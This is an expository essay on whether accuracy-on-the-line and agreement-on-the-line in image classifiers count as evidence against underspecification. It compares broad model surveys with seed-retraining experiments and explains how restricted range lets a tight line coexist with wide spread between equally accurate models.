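# Accuracy-on-the-line and agreement-on-the-line as evidence against underspecification

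## What underspecification claims and what a straight line across models would show

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that score about the same on ordinary tests but behave differently when the data change. Accuracy-on-the-line seems hard to reconcile with underspecification. Across many models, accuracy on changed data is often close to a fixed, rising function of accuracy on ordinary test data, so the ordinary score roughly predicts the other. Agreement-on-the-line is a related regularity in how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. If such lines were general and exact, equally accurate models could hardly differ in how they behave when the data change.

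Whether the line holds affects how to choose a model before seeing the data it will be used on. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that where the line holds, one can simply choose the model with the best ordinary test score. Where a procedure is underspecified, several models tie on that score, and the one chosen may perform poorly on the new data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing models when the link between data source and label changes, describes the line as a useful heuristic for model selection but notes that it does not appear on every benchmark.

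### Ordinary tests and shifted data

Suppose a developer wants a model that tells cows from camels in photographs. She collects labelled photographs from some source. The training distribution is the probability with which that source yields each combination of image and label. Before training, she sets aside a random part of the collection as the held-out test set. The model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, also called held-out accuracy, is the share of this set that it labels correctly.

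Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is later used on, for example because the data come from a new camera or another country. Accuracy on the later data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, or shifted accuracy. A good held-out score guarantees good accuracy only on further data from the original source.

A model can fail under shift by relying on a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training distribution but elsewhere doesn't, or predicts the opposite. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example. If most cows in the training data stand on pasture and most camels on sand, a model may learn to call any animal on green grass a cow.

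The pipeline is everything that turns data into a model: the network's design, the training algorithm and its settings, the held-out check, and a random seed. The seed is an arbitrarily chosen number that starts the random-number generator, and it typically determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

### The near-optimal set

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) consider a pipeline that picks a function f from a class of candidates by reducing the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. This is the average penalty for wrong answers on inputs X with labels Y from the training distribution. They call the pipeline underspecified if it could return many functions with similar expected loss.

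Those functions make up the near-optimal set, written F*. The definition sets no numerical cut-off, so someone has to judge which ID scores count as practically the same. A large set is harmless in itself, since many settings of a network's weights can give the same predictions. It becomes a problem when members of the set generalise differently beyond the training distribution. The set may well contain a model that recognises cows by their shape, but a pipeline that is sensitive only to ID performance can't distinguish it from the others, so something arbitrary like the seed determines which model is chosen. In the debate about accuracy-on-the-line, "underspecification" usually means this problematic case.

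The paper's simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate βIS/N − I/D. Here β is the transmission rate, D the average number of days a person stays infectious, N the population and S the number of people still susceptible. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and D separately.

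Setting β = 0.75 and D = 2 gives growth of 0.25 a day, as does setting β = 0.30 and D = 20, and both fit the early weeks about equally well. But the epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected if the infectious period D is 2 days, and about 53% if it is 20 days. The forecast therefore depends on the starting guess for D. Outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious, helps settle the forecast, but fitting the early counts more carefully does not.

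### Underspecified and structural failures

Models can also fail under shift because high ID accuracy conflicts with the desired behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. In their dermatology example, doctors marked suspicious lesions with surgical ink, and a network trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on held-out data has to use it. In deployment, the model would help make the diagnosis before any ink was there. All models with high ID accuracy share this defect, so retraining with a new seed does not remove it.

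An underspecified failure involves no such conflict. The training distribution lacks the information that would separate the right solution from a shortcut, and models from the same pipeline come out differently. The visible sign is variation between models under shift, in addition to any loss of accuracy they share. Fixing a structural failure lowers ID accuracy because it removes a feature that does predict the label in the training distribution. Fixing an underspecified failure should lower ID accuracy little or not at all, because the near-optimal set already contains a suitable model and the developer only needs a further criterion to find it.

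A stress test is an evaluation designed to supply that missing information, by probing behaviour that ID accuracy does not check. It can take several forms:

- A stratified test breaks down performance on an ordinary test set by subgroup, for instance by skin type.
- A shifted test measures average performance on data from another distribution, such as photographs with artificial snow.
- A contrastive test changes individual inputs in ways that should not matter and records whether the output changes.

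Accuracy-on-the-line is a statement about shifted tests only.

### One point per model

To make the plot behind the phrase "on the line", Miller and colleagues train many models on one distribution, test each on an ID set and an OOD set, and draw one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

Classical theory does not require these points to line up. It gives bounds of the form |ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d, where d measures the distance between the two distributions. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 60% upwards. The points can satisfy this bound whether they form a straight line or are widely scattered.

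Both axes normally use the probit scale, which passes each accuracy through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. An accuracy of 50% maps to 0, 84% to about 1, and 97.7% to about 2. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so on an ordinary scale a straight trend must eventually bend or stop, while the probit scale stretches the crowded region near the top. A line on this scale has the form

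Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

With slope a = 1 and intercept b = −0.5, a model with 84% ID accuracy has about 69% OOD accuracy, and a model with 97.7% ID accuracy has about 93%. The first drop is 15 points and the second is between 4 and 5, but they are equal on the probit scale. A tight line therefore shows that models' accuracy losses are predictable, not that the models are robust.

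The usual measure of tightness is R-squared, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line is no better than predicting the average OOD accuracy for every model. A model's residual is its vertical distance from the line.

### Rising, vertical and falling

A toy version of the cow-and-camel task, with invented numbers, produces the three patterns that matter most for the dispute. Each model classifies a random share w of the images by the background and the rest by the animal's shape, so its accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of the two cues.

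| Pattern | Shape cue correct (ID, OOD) | Background cue correct (ID, OOD) | As w goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 90%, 80% | 95%, 88% | ID rises from 90% to 95%, OOD rises from 80% to 88% |
| Vertical spread | 95%, 95% | 95%, 5% | ID stays at 95%, OOD falls from 95% to 5% |
| Falling line | 90%, 90% | 95%, 5% | ID rises from 90% to 95%, OOD falls from 90% to 5% |

The vertical spread is underspecification, because all the models belong to the near-optimal set and held-out data give no reason to prefer one over another.

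In the falling case, also called an inverse line, the near-optimal set contains only models that rely on the background, and they all do badly once the backgrounds swap. This is the structural failure, which Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) call misspecification in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They also warn that anyone who keeps only the models with the highest ID accuracy sees a thin vertical slice of the plot, and would not be able to see that the whole plot slopes downwards.

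In the rising case, the best model ignores the animal altogether, but you cannot tell this from the plot because the background stays informative after the shift. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that people commonly take a rising line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. The toy example shows that this inference can fail. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to real benchmarks, because a test set cannot show which models depend on a spurious correlation if that correlation does not change in a harmful way.

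Real plots can also be flat, with low OOD accuracy for every model, or show no trend. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, interpret a flat plot as a failure to transfer anything from the training data. Teney and colleagues count the absence of a trend as another form of underspecification, in which the models also differ in ID accuracy.

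### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that machine learning is underspecified can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that ID accuracy is nearly useless for predicting OOD accuracy. The weak claim is that models with equal ID accuracy can still differ in important ways under distribution shift.

D'Amour and colleagues define the weak claim. The models in their near-optimal set all have about the same ID performance, so the definition has no bearing on whether a model with 95% ID accuracy will usually have higher OOD accuracy than one with 70%. Even so, Wenzel and colleagues present the idea of a general linear trend as contradicting D'Amour and colleagues' paper. That is fair only if the disputed claim is the strong one, or if the models fall exactly on the line, with no residual variation.

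A tight rising line across models with widely different ID accuracy would refute the strong claim for the shift in question. (So would a tight falling line, though a developer would then have to choose models the other way round.)

The weak claim is much harder to refute with the same plot, because R-squared can be close to 1 even when models with the same ID accuracy differ by several points of OOD accuracy. Suppose the OOD accuracies of a large collection of models have a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 15 points, and the models scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Leaving the probit scale aside, R-squared is 1 − 1.5²/15² = 0.99. But if the scatter is normally distributed, the best and worst of fifty models with identical ID accuracy will differ by nearly 7 points of OOD accuracy on average. The line explains none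 of that difference, because it predicts the same OOD accuracy for all fifty.

Models in a narrow vertical column of the plot have practically equal ID accuracy. If many such models had OOD accuracies that differed by no more than sampling error would explain, that would count against the weak claim. Sampling error is larger on smaller test sets. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation is 0.4 points on 10,000 images and 2.3 points on 300.

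D'Amour and colleagues check how much stress-test results vary between models and whether that variation reflects systematic differences between them. They also check whether small differences in ID performance predict the variation. If so, the near-optimal set was too broad for its models to be treated as equal.

Miller and colleagues formally define the band around the line. A family of models has the α-approximate correlation property if a fixed function of ID accuracy predicts every model's OOD accuracy to within α. Two models with the same ID accuracy can then differ by at most 2α in OOD accuracy. For several image benchmarks, they conjecture an α of one percentage point for models trained in the standard way on the ID data alone, which would cap the difference at two points.

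Even an α of zero would be evidence only about average accuracy on one shifted dataset. Two models can both score 80% on that dataset while one fails on night-time photographs and the other on young animals, and a stratified test would reveal the difference. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats underspecification as a matter of degree, present to some extent in all but the simplest tasks and models. On that view, the weak claim is almost certainly true of any large network in some respect, and it is more useful to measure how much equally accurate models differ in the behaviour an application needs.

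## Testing many different models on the same pair of datasets

Accuracy-on-the-line came out of experiments on overfitting to test sets, a separate concern from underspecification. By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same few public test sets, and nobody knew how much of the progress would carry over to new images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. A wide range of neural networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures, but the more recent and more accurate networks lost less.

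### The rebuilt test sets

A year later, in a larger study called *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same parent collection of images and matched the keywords behind each class, and two of them stood in for the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for images from a similar period, then paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given class, in a task modelled on the original one. The new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, has about 10,000.

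Models lost 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Their ranking hardly changed, though, and a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well. In percentage points, the fitted lines were

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet).

A slope above 1 means each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point gained on the new one. Overfitting to the old test set should produce a slope below 1. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning against that set, so if their gains had been specific to its images, their advantage would have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude a kind of overfitting that affects every model about equally. But the result makes it reasonable to treat differences in the old score as real differences in ID accuracy.

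These lines use ordinary percentages, and they fit worst at the ends. Fisher vectors, an image-recognition method from before the neural-network era, scored 35.1% on the old ImageNet test set. The formula gives 18.8% on the new one, but the measured accuracy was 24.1%. The probit scale removes most of this error. A probit line through just the Fisher-vector model and PNASNet, the most accurate network on the old test set, comes within one percentage point of the measured accuracy of all six other ImageNet models whose scores appear in the paper's main text. On the old test set, those six range from AlexNet at 56.5% to NASNet at 82.5%.

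On the probit scale, the same published scores give a slope of about 0.97 for ImageNet and 1.00 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 slope of 1.69 before conversion therefore mostly reflects the crowding of accuracies near 100%, and is weak evidence that more accurate models are also more robust.

To find out why the new images were harder, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates, which differed in how often workers had to pick an image for its class before it qualified. On the version with the most frequently picked images, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. On the version that best matched the original's picking rate (the one behind the results above), it was 12 points lower. For all three versions, plotting the models' new accuracy against their original accuracy gave a nearly straight line. A seemingly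 minor choice in cleaning the data could therefore move the line by 14 points without making it less straight.

Some of the drop on ImageNet-V2 also comes from the standard scoring rule, which accepts only one label per photograph even though many photographs show several things. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compares 315 pretrained networks on both test sets and finds that the gap falls below one percentage point for 78 of them when any valid label counts as correct. By this account, ImageNet-V2 is a mild shift, so a tight line there is only modest evidence about a change of country, camera or hospital.

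### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets and the usual neural networks. For each plot of ID against OOD accuracy, they trained the models independently, varying the architecture, training algorithm, random seed and amount of data. In all, they trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. These evaluations are not all of independent models, since a network saved after every pass through its training data can contribute hundreds. The models include several dozen neural architectures and much older methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by looking up the most similar training images.

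| Training data | OOD test set | What differs | R-squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second rebuild, other annotators | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
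| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects OOD | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS OOD | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | iWildCam-WILDS OOD | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | iWildCam-WILDS OOD | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

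The two WILDS datasets come from a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications, so they matter most for the claim that the line is not peculiar to academic test sets. In FMoW-WILDS, models classify building or land use in satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The vertical axis shows a model's accuracy in its worst of five world regions, usually Africa. A tight line here is more informative than one for average accuracy, because a model can have a high average and still do poorly in one region.

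The linear fit is much weaker on iWildCam-WILDS. The task is to identify the animal, if any, in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras in the training data and 48 others in the OOD test set. Miller and colleagues score models by macro F1, which averages a measure of correct detection over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Many species have ten or fewer test images, which makes the scores noisy and probably lowers R-squared. Still, R-squared is only 0.536 for the models trained from scratch, which are the ones most like the bulk of the CIFAR-10 collection, so nearly half of the variation is unexplained. Models pretrained on ImageNet fall on a different line and fit it more closely.

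### What slides a model along the line

Results from a mixed collection of models could fall on a line for uninteresting reasons, for instance because newer architectures are better at everything. Miller and colleagues therefore also varied one factor at a time. On CIFAR-10 they used a linear classifier on raw pixels, a random-feature model (a linear classifier on randomly chosen image features), and a ResNet, a standard deep network.

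They varied the settings widely, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 10 and ResNets of 18 to 101 layers. They also tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained every model family on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. These changes moved models a long way up and down the plot, but on CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and the fog images the points stayed on the original line, with R-squared above 0.99. On FMoW-WILDS the same held for average accuracy, while worst-region accuracy gave a somewhat looser fit, with R-squared above 0.91.

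A ResNet that stops training early, when it is only as accurate on CIFAR-10 as a random-feature model, also has about the same accuracy as that model on CIFAR-10.2, even though the two process images very differently. Someone who expects every design choice to bring its own hidden shortcuts would not have predicted this. For these shifts, architecture, settings, training time and the amount of ID data all change how accurate a model is, but they barely change the OOD accuracy that goes with a given ID accuracy.

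Later work supports the same reading for model size. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters images by gradually increasing amounts, larger networks had higher OOD accuracy. Within the DeiT3 family, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy became negative (−0.36) when ID accuracy was held fixed, so extra parameters helped under shift only because they also raised ID accuracy.

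The classical distance bounds do not predict this pattern, because they have to cover the largest accuracy gap of any model. One random-feature model falls from 85.6% on CIFAR-10 to 73.1% on CIFAR-10.1, so, ignoring sampling error, the distance d must be at least 0.125. For a Wide ResNet with 95.9% ID accuracy, the bound then allows any OOD accuracy from 83.4% upwards. The model's measured OOD accuracy is 89.7%, and a probit line through the best and worst CIFAR-10 models listed by Recht and colleagues predicts 90.2%. A distance bound can predict OOD accuracy precisely only if d is small, but d cannot be small here because ID and OOD accuracy are not nearly equal.

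### The one-point conjecture

The correlation property lets Miller and colleagues state their one-point conjecture exactly. For CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet-V2, FMoW-WILDS and similar shifts, every model in a certain family should satisfy

|Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b) − OOD accuracy| ≤ 0.01,

where the slope a and offset b are fixed for each pair of datasets. The line is straight on the probit scale, but the tolerance is one point of ordinary accuracy. The family consists of models obtained by empirical risk minimisation on the ID training data, which means choosing the model's weights to make its average loss on those examples small.

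The restriction to ID training data is necessary because models trained on other data can follow a different line, as ImageNet networks do when applied to CIFAR-10 without further training. But the restriction to empirical risk minimisation may be tighter than necessary, since nearest-neighbour classifiers minimise no loss and still fall on several of the lines.

Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable, because anyone can build a model that breaks the rule. If the Wide ResNet above guessed at random among the ten classes on half the images, its ID accuracy would fall to about 53% and its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to about 50%. The probit line gives about 36% for a model with that ID accuracy, so the mixture would be far above the line, even though it is useless. Miller and colleagues suspect that the conjecture might hold for all "useful" models trained only on ID data, but say they have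 no satisfactory way to make that precise.

The scores that Recht and colleagues list in their main text are consistent with a tolerance of one point, since all fifteen models, seven for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, are within a point of a suitable probit line. But the conjecture concerns every model, and a high R-squared over 1,060 models cannot establish that they are all this close, because a few could miss the line by several points and hardly affect R-squared.

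The test sets are also too small to show whether the conjecture holds. With 2,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the Wide ResNet's score runs from 88.3% to 91.0%, which is wider than the band the conjecture allows. With the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, the interval for a typical network is just under one percentage point either way. Comparisons between two models are more precise than these intervals suggest, since both are tested on the same images and often misclassify the same ones.

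Miller and colleagues call their experiments evidence for the conjecture but "not ultimate proof". They found a weak linear correlation or none under some shifts, including some artificial corruptions and tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital. They leave open which pairs of distributions have the correlation property, and for which models. They also do not conclude that researchers should work only on ID accuracy, since it was unclear to them whether raising it is the best or only way to raise OOD accuracy.

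### Equal accuracy in a collection of unequal models

For CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet-V2 and FMoW-WILDS, these surveys refute the strong claim of underspecification. The weak claim, which concerns models with equal ID accuracy, is harder to test with such surveys.

R-squared depends on the range of models in the plot. Suppose that OOD accuracies on the probit scale have a standard deviation of 0.6, and that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.033. R-squared is then 0.997. If the plot includes only strong models with OOD accuracies near 94.5%, and the line accounts for a standard deviation of just 0.05 among them, the same scatter gives an R-squared of about 0.70. For these models, the scatter is about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which few developers would care about. The headline fits are reported without the scatter in percentage points.

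The surveys still contain some evidence on this. Each point in Miller and colleagues' plots is normally a single trained model, not an average over seeds, so any effect of the seed shows up as scatter. The models at a given ID accuracy also come from different architectures and training methods. They probably differ at least as much as repeated runs of a single pipeline would, so checking whether they fall close to one line is, if anything, a demanding test. For example, ResNet-152 and Inception v3 have ID accuracies of 78.3% and 78.0%, and OOD accuracies on ImageNet-V2 of 67.0% and 66.1%. Serious underspecification therefore seems unlikely, at least for the average score on a mild shift like this one.

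The argument is weaker if the tested models are more alike than their names suggest. Recht and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives an approximately linear trend from the assumption that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply. If similarity produces the line, then a survey describes only the models that researchers happen to train, and the near-optimal set may contain quite different ones that nobody has sampled. Pooling examples may also hide differences between models. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the rising line is often an artifact of averaging over a mixed set of OOD examples.

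A more direct design would compare models at the same ID accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet, does this with checkpoints, the saved states of a network during training. It picks checkpoints from each method that have reached a common ID accuracy, then compares how much of that accuracy they keep on sketches, artistic renditions and other shifted images. Any difference is therefore vertical. However, one method's checkpoint may come from the middle of training and another's from the end, so the stage of training can affect the comparison.

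### Surveys of current models

Recent surveys mostly confirm that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, but they show more vertical spread than the early plots did. The largest survey, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), tested 326 image models. It divides each model's OOD accuracy by its ID accuracy and averages the result over five datasets of sketches, artistic renditions, edge drawings, silhouettes and images with altered textures. These are bigger changes than ImageNet-V2, which the survey does not include. More accurate models tend to keep a larger share of their accuracy, but this is a correlation between rankings, so it doesn't measure how closely the models follow a line.

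Hesse and colleagues' group averages are more revealing. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, a newer type of architecture, using groups with similar numbers of parameters and the same average ID accuracy, 81%. Under shift, the convolutional networks kept 54% of that accuracy and the transformers kept 62%, or roughly 44% and 50% OOD accuracy. The researchers advise caution because they could not control this comparison as closely as their others.

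Training recipes appear to matter even more. For one set of 19 architectures, standard training gave 79% ID accuracy, of which 52% survived the shift. With a recipe known as A1, which combines long training with several modern techniques, the same architectures reached 80% but kept only 31%. That would be a very large difference at almost equal ID accuracy. In the same comparison, however, the share of accuracy that survives common image corruptions collapses from 50% to 6%, which is so extreme that the result needs an independent repeat before it can carry much weight. (Models trained on both images and text depart from the pattern in the other direction, with much higher OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy would suggest.)

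The size of the shift seems to matter too. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) covers models that learned their image features without labels. On ImageNet-V2, they lose about as much accuracy as ordinary supervised models, 11 to 14 points, but on artistic renditions their ranking changes substantially. The best and worst of these models are only 8.7 points apart on the original ImageNet test set, so here too a line fitted to a wide range of models would probably be little help in ranking them.

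The relation is looser for medical images. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compared 44 chest X-ray models on data from other hospitals. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. On a probit scale, the correlation between AUROC on the original data and AUROC on the new data was 0.80 for a Vietnamese dataset and 0.79 and 0.83 for two American ones. These correlations correspond to R-squared values between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.98 or more for most of Miller and colleagues' fits. The correlation was only 0.45 on a fourth dataset, but that test covers only pneumonia, while the original AUROC is an average over fourteen conditions.

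Mahbub and Biswas also looked at whether the residuals are predictable. Using only the original hospital's images, they computed an index of whether a model's outputs differ less between two X-rays of one patient than between X-rays of different patients. On the three datasets with the tighter relation, the index has a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.51 with the models' distances from the line. Sampling noise on the new data would not correlate with anything measured on the old data, so at least some of the deviations are lasting differences between models. Some of those differences probably come from the mix of training methods, since the index almost perfectly separates fully trained networks from ones that reuse frozen, pretrained features. Still, the finding suggests that ID images can contain information about OOD performance that the ID score doesn't capture.

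## Retraining one pipeline many times

A survey compares models that differ in many ways at once. To see what models a single pipeline can produce, a researcher can retrain the model with different random seeds while keeping the data, architecture and settings fixed. If runs with the same ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy by more than sampling error would explain, the pipeline is underspecified, and the difference can't be due to architecture.

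Miller and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues among the studies in which models with similar in-distribution performance perform differently under distribution shift, and contrast these studies with the straight lines found on the rebuilt test sets. The two bodies of evidence conflict much less than this contrast suggests, because the same plot can show a nearly perfect line across different models and a real spread between retrained copies of one model.

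### The protocol

D'Amour and colleagues train a set of models that differ only in their seed and confirm that ID accuracy is practically the same for all of them. Then they run stress tests and check three things:

- Size: does accuracy vary more on the stress test than on held-out data?
- Predictability: do the models with slightly higher ID accuracy also do better on the stress test? They measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
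- Systematic differences: do the differences belong to the models, or are they luck with particular test images? For the image models they used permutation tests, which show how often a random reshuffling of the results would give an equally strong pattern.

The seed matters only because training amplifies tiny differences. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) kept the seed of a small image network fixed and multiplied one of its initial weights by 1.001. After long training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Accuracy also varied about as much when only the initial weights changed as when the initial weights, the order of the examples and the random image distortions all changed. A developer therefore can't reduce the variation by fixing one source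 of randomness. Fixing all of them makes training repeatable, but the resulting model is still an arbitrary choice.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet. The copies had a mean ID accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They then stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet test photographs with artificial corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur, and on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

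The 50 networks are badly underspecified for strong pixelation but barely underspecified for altered brightness or ObjectNet. On strongly pixelated images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 such models typically differ by almost 11 points, compared with about half a point on clean images. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on images with altered brightness and 0.2 on ObjectNet, so the best and worst would differ by about 1.3 and 0.9 points.

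D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, write that accuracy on some of these tests "varied by orders of magnitude more" than on the standard test. This is true of the variance for pixelation, which is nearly 500 times as large. The standard deviation, which is closer to what a developer cares about, is 22 times as large for pixelation and only two or three times as large for brightness and ObjectNet.

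A second experiment used BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet, each with a different seed. The pattern was similar, so starting from the same heavily pretrained network does not make the copies behave alike under shift.

The rank correlation between ID accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for the ResNets and 0.47 for the BiT models. These figures are rough because there were so few models. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.06 to 0.47 for the ResNets and 0.13 to 0.71 for the BiT models. The small differences in ID accuracy among the BiT models therefore probably help predict ObjectNet accuracy, which counts a little against treating those 30 models as equivalent. For the ImageNet-C corruptions, the intervals included zero.

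A model's performance on one corruption is also a poor predictor of its performance on another, which D'Amour and Heller illustrate by following one arbitrarily chosen network through several corruptions. It would therefore be a mistake to classify seeds as producing generally robust or fragile models.

They also tested networks for diabetic eye disease on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the seed affected performance more than standard validation would suggest. Networks for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied. The skin-type result needs more caution, because a subgroup has fewer test images than the whole set, which by itself makes its score noisier. In models that predict acute kidney injury from health records, the seed affected how much the model relied on signs of how the hospital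 operates rather than on the patient's physiology.

The clearest case involves genetic risk scores rather than neural networks. A genetic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so within one population several of them may predict the trait equally well, though perhaps only one affects it. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in which of these interchangeable variants they used. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the original population and in a different one was 0.135. With 1,000 scores, that is distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank. The training data do not show which variant in each cluster affects the trait, and the clusters differ between populations.

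### How a tight line can hide a wide spread

All this is compatible with a near-perfect line. Suppose that models follow a line with slope a on the probit scale. Let s be the standard deviation of their ID accuracies on that scale and r the standard deviation of their residuals. If the residuals are unrelated to ID accuracy, then

R² = a²s² / (a²s² + r²).

If a broad survey has a slope of 1, an ID spread s of 0.8 and a residual spread r of 0.05, its R-squared is 0.64/0.6425, or about 0.996. If its average ID accuracy is 84%, most of its models have ID accuracies between about 58% and 96%.

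If retrained copies of one model replace the survey, while the line and residuals stay the same, the ID spread is only 0.0035. This restriction of range, as statisticians call it, lowers R-squared to about 0.005. Near 60% OOD accuracy, the standard deviation of the residuals is still equivalent to about 2 percentage points. A researcher using the survey would report an almost perfect line, and one using the retrained copies would report no relation, although both had sampled from the same line with the same scatter.

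A low correlation between copies is therefore weak evidence against the line. In the second case the expected correlation is only 0.07, and with 50 models a 95% interval would usually include zero. We would expect intervals like those D'Amour and colleagues report on ImageNet-C whether or not different models fall on a line.

For the actual ResNets, comparing the spread under shift with the spread that a line would predict is more informative. Near 76% accuracy, one probit unit corresponds to about 31 percentage points, so an ID spread of 0.11 points is about 0.0035 units. A line of slope 1 predicts the same spread of 0.0035 units OOD, which is 0.10 to 0.14 percentage points for any OOD accuracy between 20% and 80%. If the line explained everything, the copies should therefore differ by roughly 0.1 point under shift.

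On pixelated images, the observed spread is about 25 times that, but on ObjectNet it is only about twice that. The one-point tolerance in Miller and colleagues' conjecture equals five standard deviations on ObjectNet, so seed variation alone would almost never break the conjecture if it applied to that dataset. On pixelated images, where the standard deviation is 2.4 points, only about a third of the copies would be within one point of their own average. ImageNet-C is not among the datasets named in the conjecture, so the pixelation result shows how far the rule can be extended but does not refute it.

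Even the pixelation result would be hard to see in a survey of many models. For accuracies between 20% and 80%, a spread of 2.4 points is 0.06 to 0.09 probit units. If this were the only scatter around the line, and the models' ID accuracies had a spread of 0.8 probit units, R-squared would still be about 0.99, even though two copies of the same network may differ by ten points.

D'Amour and colleagues do not seem to have discussed the line findings prominently. The 2021 summary by D'Amour and Heller and the 2022 journal version of the original paper both appeared after Miller and colleagues' study, but neither the summary nor the journal version's abstract mentions the lines. The abstract repeats that models with equally strong test performance can behave very differently in deployment. The restricted-range argument is consistent with that claim, but it implies that how differently the models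 behave depends heavily on the shift.

### How much of the spread is noise

Copies of a model can also get different scores because the test set is finite. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes an experiment by David Picard in which the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 seeds differed by 0.5 points on ImageNet. Picard found this worrying because researchers widely treat a gain of that size as progress.

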